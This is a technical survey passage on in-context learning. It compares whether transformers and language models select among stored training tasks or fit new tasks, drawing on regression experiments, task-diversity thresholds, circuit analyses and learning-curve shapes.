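Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights predicted the labels of new objects with 67–83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When Liu and colleagues asked the models for the rule, they usually named nearly all of the right attributes but never listed exactly the right set. Applying the stated rules to the same objects gave only 50–63% accuracy, and mislabeled about a third of the objects the models had labeled correctly.

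The models' predictions were also much less accurate than the rule would have made them. This is better evidence that they hadn't learned the rule than their failure to state it, since most people can't state the grammar of their own language. The models did much better when Liu and colleagues told them the rule, so applying it was not the main obstacle. Their accuracy fits a rougher method, such as comparing the new object with similar examples or giving some weight to every attribute. By the criterion of unstored mappings, they had learned something from the prompt other than the mapping that generated the labels.

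Liu and colleagues closed the gap by fine-tuning a much smaller model, with 7 billion weights, on rules of the "at least *m*" kind. The model then recovered 97% of new rules from their examples and predicted labels with 98% accuracy. It did about as well on rules that required all the conditions or any one of them. Liu and colleagues count these as forms it had not trained on, but both are special cases of the trained form, because "any" means at least one and "all" means at least as many as there are conditions. Fine-tuning taught the model this family of rules, so the prompt had to supply only the parameters.

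### The grade each experiment reaches

| Experiment | What was new | What the model could already have had |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract labels (Pan and colleagues; Gao and Gao) | Label names | The classes themselves |
| Flipped labels (Wei and colleagues; Kossen and colleagues) | Pairing | The classes, the labels and the idea of reversing them |
| Minus sign used for addition | Pairing | Addition |
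| Private messages (Kossen and colleagues) | Parameters | Features that distinguish writers |
| Points in 16 dimensions (Wei and colleagues) | Parameters, partly acquired | Linear rules, or comparison with similar points |
| Word ciphers (Fang and colleagues) | Parameters, partly acquired | Word substitution and the original task |
| Colour permutations (Engdahl and colleagues) | Parameters | Practice on similar puzzles |
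| Hidden rules (Liu and colleagues) | Parameters, partly acquired | Rules built from "all", "any" and "at least" |

The private messages and the colour permutations are the strongest cases. They are hard to explain if the model only selects from a list of complete mappings, because the list would have to include how two particular strangers write, or thousands of colour tables. The model could still be selecting a family of mappings and taking that family's parameters from the prompt.

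None of the experiments tests a new family. The rules about third letters and digits that Gao and Gao's models failed on come closest, but ordinary text describes even those. This problem is hard to avoid with language models because a researcher has to specify a family to test it, and a family simple enough to specify in a sentence has probably appeared somewhere in the training text. With small models trained from scratch, researchers can choose every training task and then check whether the model's predictions remain limited to those tasks.

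## Testing whether predictions stay tied to the training tasks

A model that only selects from the tasks it met in training will make predictions close to those tasks even when the examples fit none of them, while a model that has a procedure for fitting new tasks will make predictions that follow the examples. Most researchers who run this test use small transformers trained on linear regression, where they can calculate exactly what an ideal model of either kind would predict.

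### Two reference predictors

Suppose that training used *M* coefficient vectors, w₁ to w_M, equally often, and that each output is w·x plus normally distributed noise of variance σ². The stored-task predictor applies Bayes' rule to this list. It gives each stored vector the weight

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the total squared error that wᵢ makes on the examples in the prompt. Its estimate of the coefficients is the weighted average

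ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ,

and its prediction for a query is the dot product of ŵ with the query. Nothing can have a lower average error on the training tasks.

The broad-prior predictor instead assumes that the coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, which allows every possible vector. Bayes' rule then gives ridge regression,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. With a single variable, this is the slope formula from the continuous version of the selection theory. The training tasks don't appear in it at all.

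For example, suppose the stored tasks are lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 2, the true slope is 1.6, and σ² is 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every example have input 1 and output exactly 1.6.

| Examples | Slope from the stored-task predictor | Slope from the broad-prior predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.58 |

After one example, the stored-task predictor is right by luck, because it is still averaging the two stored slopes. With more examples, it puts more weight on the nearer stored slope, which is wrong. The broad-prior predictor starts too low and approaches 1.6. With enough examples, the two predictors give clearly different answers, so we can measure which one a trained transformer is closer to.

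### How many training tasks are enough

Garg and colleagues found that training on 10,000 coefficient vectors worked almost as well as training on 32 million. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of vectors up to about a million. Their functions had eight variables, the noise variance was 0.25 and each prompt held up to 16 examples. In the main comparison, every transformer trained on 128 million prompts with fresh inputs and noise, and only the number of different coefficient vectors used to generate them changed.

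With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the stored-task predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. It then did much better on new tasks than the stored-task predictor could, but slightly worse on the training tasks, so it wasn't fully minimising its training error.

This change was gradual, but Raventós and colleagues found a sharper one when they doubled and quadrupled the amount of training without adding tasks. The extra training made the transformer less like ridge regression when there were up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but more like it when there were 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more. They call this reversal an algorithmic phase transition. The result at 2¹⁵ tasks and above is surprising because one would expect more practice on the same tasks to tie a model more closely to them.

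A short calculation shows why success with 32,768 tasks is hard to attribute to selection. The difference between two randomly drawn coefficient vectors has variance 2 in each of its eight coordinates, so their squared distance is twice a chi-squared variable with eight degrees of freedom. With these inputs, the squared distance is also the average squared error from using one vector in place of the other, ignoring noise. A chi-squared variable of this kind falls below 1.88 one time in 64, so on average one of 64 stored vectors lies within a squared distance of 3.77 of a new vector, or 0.47 per dimension. With 32,768 stored vectors, the cut-off drops to 0.34 and the squared distance to 0.085 per dimension. These figures roughly estimate the squared distance to the nearest stored task.

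Least squares on *n* examples has an expected error of σ²/(n − 9) per dimension here. For 16 examples that is 0.25/7, or about 0.036. (The transformer's last prediction comes after only 15 complete examples, which raises the figure to 0.042.) Using the nearest of 64 stored tasks gives about 13 times the error of least squares, and using the nearest of 32,768 still gives at least twice the error. The stored-task predictor can improve on this a little by averaging several neighbours, but Raventós and colleagues found that with 32,768 tasks it was still much less accurate than ridge regression, while the transformer matched ridge regression.

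They also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the transformer's error at the midpoint was the same as the stored-task predictor's. With 1,024 it was lower, and with 32,768 it was as low as ridge regression's.

A transformer might still be selecting among stored tasks but remembering them imprecisely, which would let it cover some of the gaps between them. To check this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored vector in the reference predictor with a small cloud of vectors, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. The threshold also rose slowly with the number of variables, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with eight variables to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. If the transformer had depended on having a similar task in storage, the threshold should have risen far faster, because halving the squared distance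 to the nearest stored task takes about 16 times as many tasks in eight dimensions and about 65,000 times as many in 32.

The number of training tasks above which a model stops selecting among them also depends on the network and how it is trained. For a smaller transformer, this threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero during training, lowered it.

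This result also limits what the tripling example shows. A task with a prior of zero can never gain weight in an ideal Bayesian predictor restricted to its training tasks, but a trained network doesn't have to be such a predictor. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also shows theoretically that sufficiently diverse training can produce good predictions in regions where the training distribution has zero probability.

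### Fit against simplicity

Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from Bayes' rule with the training tasks as the prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, object that ridge regression is also Bayesian, but with a broader prior. They wanted to explain why training would produce that broader prior when the stored-task predictor has lower training error.

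Their answer is that networks favour simple solutions. Ridge regression takes a few lines of code however many tasks there are, while the stored-task predictor also needs the list of tasks. At 16 bits per coefficient, 64 vectors of eight coefficients take up about 8,000 bits and 32,768 of them take up about 4.2 million. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as Bayesian inference between the two predictors. After *N* training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the stored-task predictor is

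γN^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_S^β − K_B^β).

Here ΔL is how much lower the training loss is for the stored-task predictor than for the broad-prior predictor, and K_S and K_B are their respective complexities. They estimated each complexity as the compressed size of the predictor's code and data. The numbers α, β and γ depend on the network and the kind of problem. The trained model's prediction should then be an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

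Adding training tasks favors the broad prior because it lengthens the list, which raises K_S, and brings the two predictors' answers closer together, which lowers ΔL. Adding training steps has the opposite effect because it multiplies ΔL, so a small advantage in training loss eventually outweighs a large difference in complexity.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification problem and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. For each combination of problem and network settings, they fitted the formula's three numbers to some of the transformers' predictions, then used the fitted formula to predict the rest. In linear regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions, and it did about as well on the other problems.

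That is a very good fit for a formula with three free parameters, but it is better evidence of when models switch than of why. The comparison used only prompts from training tasks, where both predictors are fairly accurate. Compressed file size is also a crude measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to represent. The formula failed in three of the classification conditions until Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the broad-prior predictor's code by five.

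### Losing the general strategy

The formula implies that a model may first acquire a general strategy and then lose it. Singh, Chan and colleagues had already observed this in a classification task in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Each prompt contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more image to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the final image, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The transformer could therefore either copy the label from the prompt or memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters.

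To see whether the model was copying labels from the prompt or recalling them from training, Singh and colleagues gave it test prompts with randomly reassigned labels, so that only copying would work. Accuracy on these prompts first rose and later fell back, although the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps.

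Deeper transformers lost the ability at a similar rate. Adding more characters slowed the loss, as did making some characters common and others rare, which is closer to how words are distributed in text. A penalty on large weights appeared to prevent the loss. But the ability was prompt lookup, so this experiment alone doesn't show that a model can lose a procedure for fitting rules.

In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, small transformers trained on fewer tasks than the threshold moved towards ridge regression early in training and then away from it. Over most of the range, the turning point came later with more tasks, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. A model's answers to new tasks can therefore depend on when its developers stopped training it.

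Researchers disagree about whether the general strategy ever becomes permanent. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers for two million steps, and those trained on more tasks than the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted the claim that more training only moves such models closer to ridge regression. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer got closer to both predictors, but it approached the stored-task predictor faster. They expect every such model to eventually turn away from ridge regression, though perhaps only after very long training.

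However, their measurements also show that the distance to ridge regression was still shrinking, so the disagreement is mainly about what would have happened if the runs had continued. Under their formula, the time needed can also become infinite if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated when the change should happen in a simpler setting, without fitting any numbers to the transformers. Each training document consists of words drawn at random from one of *D* topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for the *K* words in the vocabulary. After *t* words, the best general prediction for a word that has appeared *c* times is

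(c + 1) / (t + K).

With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that appears nine times in the first 96 has a predicted probability of (9 + 1)/(96 + 32), or about 8%. This formula works for any topic. A specialised predictor instead identifies which of the *D* training topics the document comes from. This takes fewer words from the document but requires having learned all the topics.

The topics together have about *DK* unknown probabilities, so a model needs many more than *DK* training words to learn them. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, *DK* is 16,384. The general counting rule works for every topic, so the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics. With enough topics, a model therefore learns the general rule first, and uses it for longer when there are more topics. One-layer transformers followed these predictions closely. They first improved on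 both the training topics and new ones, then kept improving on the training topics while getting worse on new ones.

In this theory, a sufficiently powerful and well-trained model eventually specialises whenever the number of topics is finite. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows how much the number of tasks can matter at a fixed length of training. Further training made its model worse on new tasks when there were ten training tasks, but kept improving it when there were 100.

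Some evidence suggests a similar loss in models trained on text. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested whether models in the style of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, could tell nouns from adjectives using the surrounding text. Their accuracy on arbitrary new tokens fell to chance after fairly few training steps. A weaker form of the ability also declined, but much more slowly. The test concerned parts of speech, not tasks shown through examples, so it doesn't show that today's language models lose their ability to fit new tasks.

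### Separate circuits for selecting and estimating

When a model's predictions switch from matching one reference predictor to matching the other, its internal mechanism might change too. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found such a change in a two-layer transformer they trained on sequences from ten-state Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, so each chain is a 10 × 10 table of probabilities. Task diversity was the number of different chains in training.

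One circuit estimates the table from the prompt by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and tallying what came next, which works for any chain. The other circuit identifies a stored chain. It encodes every pair of neighbouring states and averages the codes into a single vector, which it uses to retrieve the chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the first chain.

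With fewer than about 94 chains, the model never developed the estimating circuit. Above that number, the estimating circuit formed first, but the recognition circuit could later replace it. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than about 7,000 chains, the model would never switch. They extrapolated this figure from how the time before the switch grew with the number of chains.

The two thresholds seem to have different causes. The lower one depends on which circuit develops faster. Slowing the estimating circuit roughly doubled this threshold, and helping the model memorise by telling it which chain it was seeing raised it tenfold. The upper one appears to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. If that is right, a model of limited size could keep its general strategy indefinitely, contrary to what Wurgaft and colleagues expect.

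The recognition circuit bears on the earlier dispute over whether a task vector is an address or a fitted parameter. In models that had memorised the chains, Gibson and colleagues could read from the vector how probable each stored chain was. The vector seemed to encode those probabilities instead of the chain's own statistics, which would make it an address. But a simplified version of the circuit, trained on enough chains and with a vector of at least about 100 numbers, came close to the general predictor on chains it had never seen. This vector could hold the whole table, and the circuit used it to read off the new chain's statistics.

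### New tasks without a special circuit

A system without such circuits can also make predictions on new tasks that follow the examples. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) used kernel regression, an older method that predicts by comparing a new input with every training input using a fixed similarity formula. They treated each whole prompt, including its examples and query, as one list of numbers. Kernel regression can't develop new internal features during training, so it can't build an induction head or anything like one. It still learned to predict well on regression tasks that weren't in its training data.

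Their explanation is that the general solution is a simplified version of the memorising one. One can write the stored-task predictor as a sum of terms that multiply together more and more numbers from the prompt. Kernel regression learns the terms with few factors first. It begins by using the average training task for every prompt. Next it learns a term of the form

Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x),

which multiplies three quantities: an example's output, its input and the query. This is the same sum as in a single step of gradient descent. It depends on the examples and works for new tasks as well as old ones. The later terms encode finer details of the particular training tasks, and learning them pulls the predictions back towards those tasks. On this account, a model that generalises simply hasn't finished memorising.

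The three-factor term only approximates ridge regression. With *L* examples and *d* variables, it recovers about L/(L + d + 1) of the true coefficients, so the approximation improves with longer prompts. With 16 examples and eight variables, it recovers about 64%. A transformer that closely matches ridge regression in that case must therefore compute more than this term.

Turnbull and Simon also found that how the training tasks are arranged matters more than how many there are. They trained a simple network with fixed features on only four tasks with three variables, chosen so that their coefficient vectors averaged zero and were equally spread in every direction. The network predicted almost perfectly on new tasks. Even after a billion prompts it had not memorised the training tasks, though in theory it eventually would.

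The same idea worked in 12-layer transformers. Turnbull and Simon trained each one on 256 tasks, but adjusted the tasks' coefficients to change how far their distribution departed from a normal one. Transformers trained on ordinary random draws began to memorise first. Those trained on tasks with smaller departures took longer, and the transformer trained on tasks with no fourth-order departure stayed close to the general solution throughout training. The number of training tasks alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a model will select among them.

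*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) suggests that the ability to learn features helps. In its experiments, greater task diversity made a kernel method better on new tasks but worse on the training tasks. For a method that could learn features, greater diversity mainly improved performance on new tasks.

These results weaken one argument for the learned-algorithm view, because a model can follow the examples on new tasks without having acquired a separate learning procedure. It may instead have learned an incomplete version of the stored-task predictor. The kernel method still passes the test, since its predictions don't stay tied to the training tasks. But the test is about what a model predicts, and several mechanisms can produce the same predictions. Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and they leave its extension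 to natural language for future work.

### Looking for inherited preferences in language models

Researchers can't write down the stored-task predictor for a language model, because they don't have a list of the tasks in its training data. They can only guess which tasks were common and check whether the model's predictions favour them. Confavreux and colleagues did this by comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples. Both start from the same weights, so the comparison shows how much this preference depends on whether the model learns from the examples in context or through fine-tuning.

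Confavreux and colleagues asked models to sort pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud". They divided the classes with a straight line and varied its angle from 0° to 90°. At 0° and 90°, only one of the two numbers matters, and at 45°, the class depends on which number is larger. A geometric learner with no bias toward particular angles should learn all of them about equally easily.

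Llama 3 with 8 billion weights learned the task with similar accuracy in context and through fine-tuning, and in both cases it did better at 0°, 45° and 90° than at other angles. In context, it overestimated the angle of a line at 30° and underestimated one at 60°, so both estimates shifted towards 45°, even with 200 examples per class. Fine-tuning produced a weaker shift. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that in-context learning relies more heavily on preferences inherited from pretraining, such as comparing two numbers to see which is larger.

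The same tendencies appeared in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, most clearly when there were few examples. They were weaker when adjectives ranging from "abysmal" to "amazing" replaced the numbers. The experiments covered one kind of task and models of up to 27 billion weights, so they don't show whether the tendencies extend to other tasks or larger models.

The order of the examples could also make the model switch to another familiar task. When the two classes strictly alternated, Llama 3 gave every query the label that would continue the alternation, even when the same number pair appeared in the prompt with the other label. This isn't necessarily a failure to learn the line, because the prompt contained both the line and the alternation, and continuing a repeating pattern is a very common task in text. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

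The shift towards 45° could come from a stored-task predictor, which behaves similarly when the true task lies between two stored ones, or from a model whose prior covers every angle but gives 45° especially high probability. Llama 3 could learn a line at 30°, which fits the second explanation better than a list of only the three easy angles. A list that also contained many other angles would fit just as well. The experiment does show that the model's prior isn't flat and that a few hundred examples don't completely overcome it.

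Researchers can control part of a language model's training by adding to it. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where particular people live. When a prompt then gave a different, invented city for one of these people, the original model always answered with the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the city it had memorised. The added training caused this change. However, the experiment tested only single facts. A similar experiment on tasks would have to add many related tasks to the training and vary their number.

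Even that would leave the tasks already present from pretraining. In the regression experiments, researchers could train a separate network for each number of tasks and draw test tasks they knew were new. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or how to measure the diversity of those tasks. One document might count as an example of translation, of a news report and of a dozen grammatical patterns.

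The test also becomes uninformative when the model has stored enough tasks. With about a million stored tasks in the eight-variable problem, the one nearest to a new task would typically be about 0.035 away per dimension, almost the same as the error of least squares after 16 examples. The two reference predictors would then give similar answers, so close agreement with ridge regression would no longer be evidence against selection. A problem with more variables would make their answers differ again, but to choose one, a researcher has to know roughly how many similar tasks the model has stored.

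## What the shape of the learning curve shows

Both reference predictors from the regression experiments improve as the prompt gets longer, but at different rates and towards different limits. If a model runs a learning algorithm, its learning curve (error or accuracy plotted against the number of in-context examples) should have the same shape as that algorithm's. Measuring a language model's curve doesn't require a list of the tasks in its training data.

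### Two ideal curves

Suppose a model has stored *M* equally likely tasks, including the true one, and each example makes every wrong task *e* (about 2.7) times less probable relative to the true task. This amount of evidence is one nat. After *k* examples, the wrong tasks together have about M·exp(−k) times the weight of the true one. If each example supplies *c* nats instead, the two weights are equal when

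k = ln M / c.

If each example provides one nat of information, identifying one task from a list of a million takes about 14 examples. Doubling the list adds less than one more.

Fitting parameters takes a different course. Suppose that the output is a linear function of *d* independent variables, each with variance one, plus noise of variance σ². With many examples, least squares estimates each coefficient with an error variance of about σ²/k. A prediction uses all *d* coefficients, so its squared error, leaving out the noise in the new output, is about

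σ²d / k.

Doubling the number of examples halves this error, and doubling the number of coefficients doubles it. If the inputs are normally distributed, the exact average error is σ²d/(k − d − 1) when *k* is greater than *d* + 1. The last column below uses this formula with four coefficients and a noise variance of one.

| Examples | Weight on the true task, out of a million | Squared error after fitting four coefficients |
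|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.80 |
| 14 | 55% | 0.44 |
| 18 | 98.5% | 0.31 |
| 40 | almost 100% | 0.11 |
| 80 | almost 100% | 0.05 |

A model that selects from a list of stored tasks does so almost entirely between the tenth and eighteenth examples, while a model that fits a task from a family to the examples improves gradually and never quite finishes. If the true task isn't on the list, the selecting model settles on the nearest stored task, and its error then stops falling. The fitting model's error can keep falling if the true task belongs to the family.

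A model can also combine retrieval and learning. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a transformer trained on several families of tasks. Its error dropped quickly over the first few examples, as it identified the right family, and most of the remaining error came from uncertainty about the particular task within that family. The transformer took longer to identify the family when the examples were noisier. A curve that starts steeply and then flattens may therefore reflect both selecting a family and fitting its parameters.

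### Rising curves without general learning

Kirsch and colleagues classify models by whether their predictions improve with more examples and whether they work on tasks that were absent from training.

| | Works only on training tasks | Also works on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does not improve with examples | Task memorisation | Zero-shot generalisation |
| Improves with examples | Task identification | General-purpose learning |

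To see which of these a transformer acquires, they made many tasks out of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they chose a random linear transformation, applied it to the pixels of every image, and shuffled the ten labels. They trained transformers on different numbers of these tasks, then compared accuracy at the start and end of a prompt.

With few training tasks, the transformer did well on them from the first prediction and didn't improve, so a single scrambled image was apparently enough to recognise the task. With more tasks, accuracy rose during the prompt, but only on tasks from training. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks, it also rose on new scramblings, including scrambled pictures of clothing from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST. This threshold falls between those Raventós and colleagues found for their smaller and larger regression transformers, although that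 may be a coincidence.

After 99 examples, the transformer trained on digits correctly classified 73.7% of newly scrambled digits and 62.2% of the clothing images. A network that learned each task by ordinary gradient descent on the same number of examples reached 70.3% and 50.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the transformer reached only 19.4%.

Two further results suggest that the transformer was no longer relying on stored tasks. First, a simpler network that received one image at a time, with no examples, could fit a number of tasks roughly proportional to its size, as expected if it had to store each one. Large transformers showed no such limit. Second, across several architectures, success depended more on the size of the working memory than on the number of weights, which makes sense if the content of each new task has to come from the prompt.

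In the middle phase, the transformer could only identify tasks from training, yet its accuracy rose with more examples. A rising curve is therefore not evidence that a model is learning rather than selecting a known task. We would expect one from almost any predictor that uses its prompt. In the mathematical model in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), a longer test prompt can only reduce the error.

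A rising curve on new tasks doesn't rule out looking up answers in the prompt. The transformer scored 100% on a dataset of random input-label pairs. Such pairs follow no rule, so it presumably matched the test input to one in the prompt. A program that copied the nearest example's label would also improve with more examples on tasks it had never encountered.

### Errors that rise before they fall

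*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* combines the two ideal curves in a single model. It assumes that the tasks in pretraining are linear functions that fall into *M* groups. Within group *m*, the coefficients vary around a centre wₘ, and each group also has its own typical inputs. The examples in a prompt have two effects on the posterior. They change the weights of the groups, as in selection, and they shift each group's centre towards the data, as in fitting. The prediction for a query *x* is

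ŷ = x · Σₘ π̃ₘw̃ₘ,

where π̃ₘ is a group's new weight and w̃ₘ its new centre. If there is only one variable and every input is 1, the new centre is

w̃ₘ = (wₘ + kδȳ) / (1 + kδ).

Here ȳ is the average output in the prompt, and δ is the variance of the coefficients within a group divided by the variance of the noise. If δ is zero, the centres never move and the model is a pure stored-task predictor. If δ is small, the model can select a group from a few examples, but it needs many more to learn by shifting that group's centre.

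This order can make the error rise before it falls. Suppose the first group has slopes centred on 3 and the second has slopes centred on −1, with equal prior weights. The variance within each group is 1 and the noise variance is 10, so δ is 0.1. The true slope is 0, which is closer to the second group, but each input in the prompt is *e* times as probable in the first. For simplicity, let every input be 1 and every output be 0, and count only the evidence in the examples.

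| Examples | Weight on the first group | Estimated slope | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.93 | 3.74 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The first few examples move weight onto the wrong group faster than they correct its centre, so the error nearly quadruples. The error takes 20 examples to return to its starting level. *Dual Operating Modes* proves that such a rise must occur if the groups are tight enough and predictions based on the most misleading group would be worse than the model's predictions without examples.

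GPT-3 showed a similar pattern on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with more. One explanation for the early drop is that a single example can suggest the wrong task. In a translation prompt, GPT-3.5 was given a question about the colour of an apple with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. It replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, so it had apparently selected question answering instead of translation. Xie and colleagues instead attributed the drop to the unfamiliar format that examples introduce. The LAMBADA scores fit either explanation.

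The later recovery doesn't show that a model has moved from selecting to fitting, either. A predictor that only selects among stored tasks can produce the same curve if it first favours a fairly good task, then a misleading one, and finally the true task, which had a very small prior. *Dual Operating Modes* reports a possible case, in which GPT-4 received examples of an altered form of addition. With two examples, 66% of its answers matched ordinary addition and 4% matched the altered rule. With 16 examples, 15% matched ordinary addition and 83% matched the altered rule. GPT-4 may have fitted a new rule, or it may have needed more evidence to select an unlikely combination of familiar steps.

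Random labels provide a better test. If a model only uses the examples to recognise sentiment classification, adding more examples with random labels should do little harm. If it also fits the labels, its accuracy should eventually fall. Min and colleagues found little harm, but they used short prompts. With longer prompts, *Dual Operating Modes* found that the error rates of newer models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2, started to rise. The error eventually rose with correct labels too, but only after many more examples, so prompt length can't account for the whole effect.

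### Prompts with thousands of examples

Language models can now take prompts long enough for researchers to follow learning curves well beyond the 10 to 100 examples that Brown and colleagues typically used. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Agarwal and colleagues from the same year that Google's Gemini 1.5 did better with many examples than with a few, in both classification and text generation. Bertsch and colleagues tested up to 3,000 examples themselves. Increasing the number from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 points on five classification datasets.

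Much of this rise may occur simply because more examples cover more categories. One of the datasets, Banking-77, contains customers' questions in 77 categories. If the categories were equally common, ten random examples would cover about 12% of them, 100 would cover 73% and 300 would cover 98%. Accuracy should rise over that whole range even for a model that only copies labels from similar questions.

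An experiment by Bertsch and colleagues supports this explanation. They let the query draw on the whole prompt, but let each example draw only on nearby examples and a block at the start. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to preserve 95% of normal performance. Choosing examples that shared words with the query also helped less in long prompts. It raised accuracy on Banking-77 by 51.5 points with one example but only 4.9 with 1,500, probably because a long random prompt already contains similar questions.

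The result with blocks counts against procedures that adjust each example's contribution based on distant examples, such as a second gradient step, which uses the residuals left by the first. But a single gradient step would still work under the restriction, because it processes each example separately and adds up the results. The experiment therefore can't distinguish this simplest kind of fitting from lookup.

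*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* tests other tasks with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily with more examples, and summarisation did so more slowly. Translation gained little, and results in science and symbolic reasoning were inconsistent. Mathematics improved only when the examples included worked solutions and the model was strong.

To measure reliance on lookup, the study removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the query or the 10% least similar, then divided the score without the least similar examples by the score without the most similar. A ratio well above one means that the similar examples mattered more. Classification had high ratios, while summarisation and mathematics had ratios near one. A ratio near one could also mean that the model ignored the examples, so it is informative only for tasks where more examples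 helped. More examples did help with summarisation, so it is better evidence than classification that models use the examples for something other than lookup, though they may be learning only the preferred length and style of a summary.

Many of these curves flatten. In experiments by Bertsch and colleagues on a dataset with 151 categories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off early, and part of their improvement came from giving fewer invalid labels. *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests models on mathematics with altered rules, reports that GPT-5 improved up to about 32 examples and then levelled off. Llama 3 8B got sharply worse after 128 examples. De Wynter found that accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples. A plateau can mean that a model has identified the task, that it has settled on the nearest task it knows, or that it can't make use of a longer prompt.

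### Fitting a formula to the curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to identify the learner by finding the formula that best fits its curve. They started from a stored list. If task *m* has prior ρₘ and gives each example probability Pₘ, Bayes' rule implies that the probability of the next example after *n* examples is

p(n) = Σₘ ρₘPₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘPₘⁿ.

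Suppose the true task has a prior of 0.01 and gives each example a probability of 0.9, while a single rival has a prior of 0.99 and gives each example a probability of 0.3. The formula gives 0.31 with no examples, 0.57 with four and 0.89 with eight. The curve is S-shaped and levels off at 0.9. Arora and colleagues multiplied *n* by an efficiency factor, estimated from the data, to allow for examples that contain more or less information.

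They compared this formula with three others that don't assume Bayesian inference. One was a power law,

Cn^(−α) + K,

which has the same form as the error from fitting parameters when α is one and *K* is the error that no amount of data removes. On small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset with five hidden concepts, all four formulas fitted about equally well. The Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5%, with an average relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. It also recovered roughly equal priors for the five concepts, which was correct.

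On seven instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the formulas had similar average relative errors, from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. A different S-shaped formula, with no Bayesian derivation, had the lowest average error. Arora and colleagues therefore say only that Bayesian inference is compatible with how language models behave.

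Averaging makes the two ideal curves even harder to tell apart. Suppose a benchmark mixes tasks whose priors range from one in ten to one in a million. If each example provides one nat of evidence, a model would select the most probable tasks after about two examples and the least probable after about 14. Each task's curve would drop suddenly, but their average would fall gradually, much like the curve of a model that fits parameters. To see the difference, researchers have to plot each task separately.

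### Plateaus, dimensions and individual predictions

A plateau on new tasks is the clearest sign of selection from a stored list, but an imperfect learning algorithm can also plateau. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained small transformers on curves made by summing waves of up to ten frequencies. They drew new coefficients for every prompt, so there was no fixed list to memorise. They then compared how many examples the transformer and the ideal Bayesian predictor needed to reach a given error.

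The transformer needed at most 10% more examples than the ideal predictor to reach modest accuracy, which took about 19 examples on average, and about 45% more to reach its highest accuracy. Its error kept falling as the prompt grew, but the squared difference between its predictions and the ideal ones stopped shrinking after a few examples.

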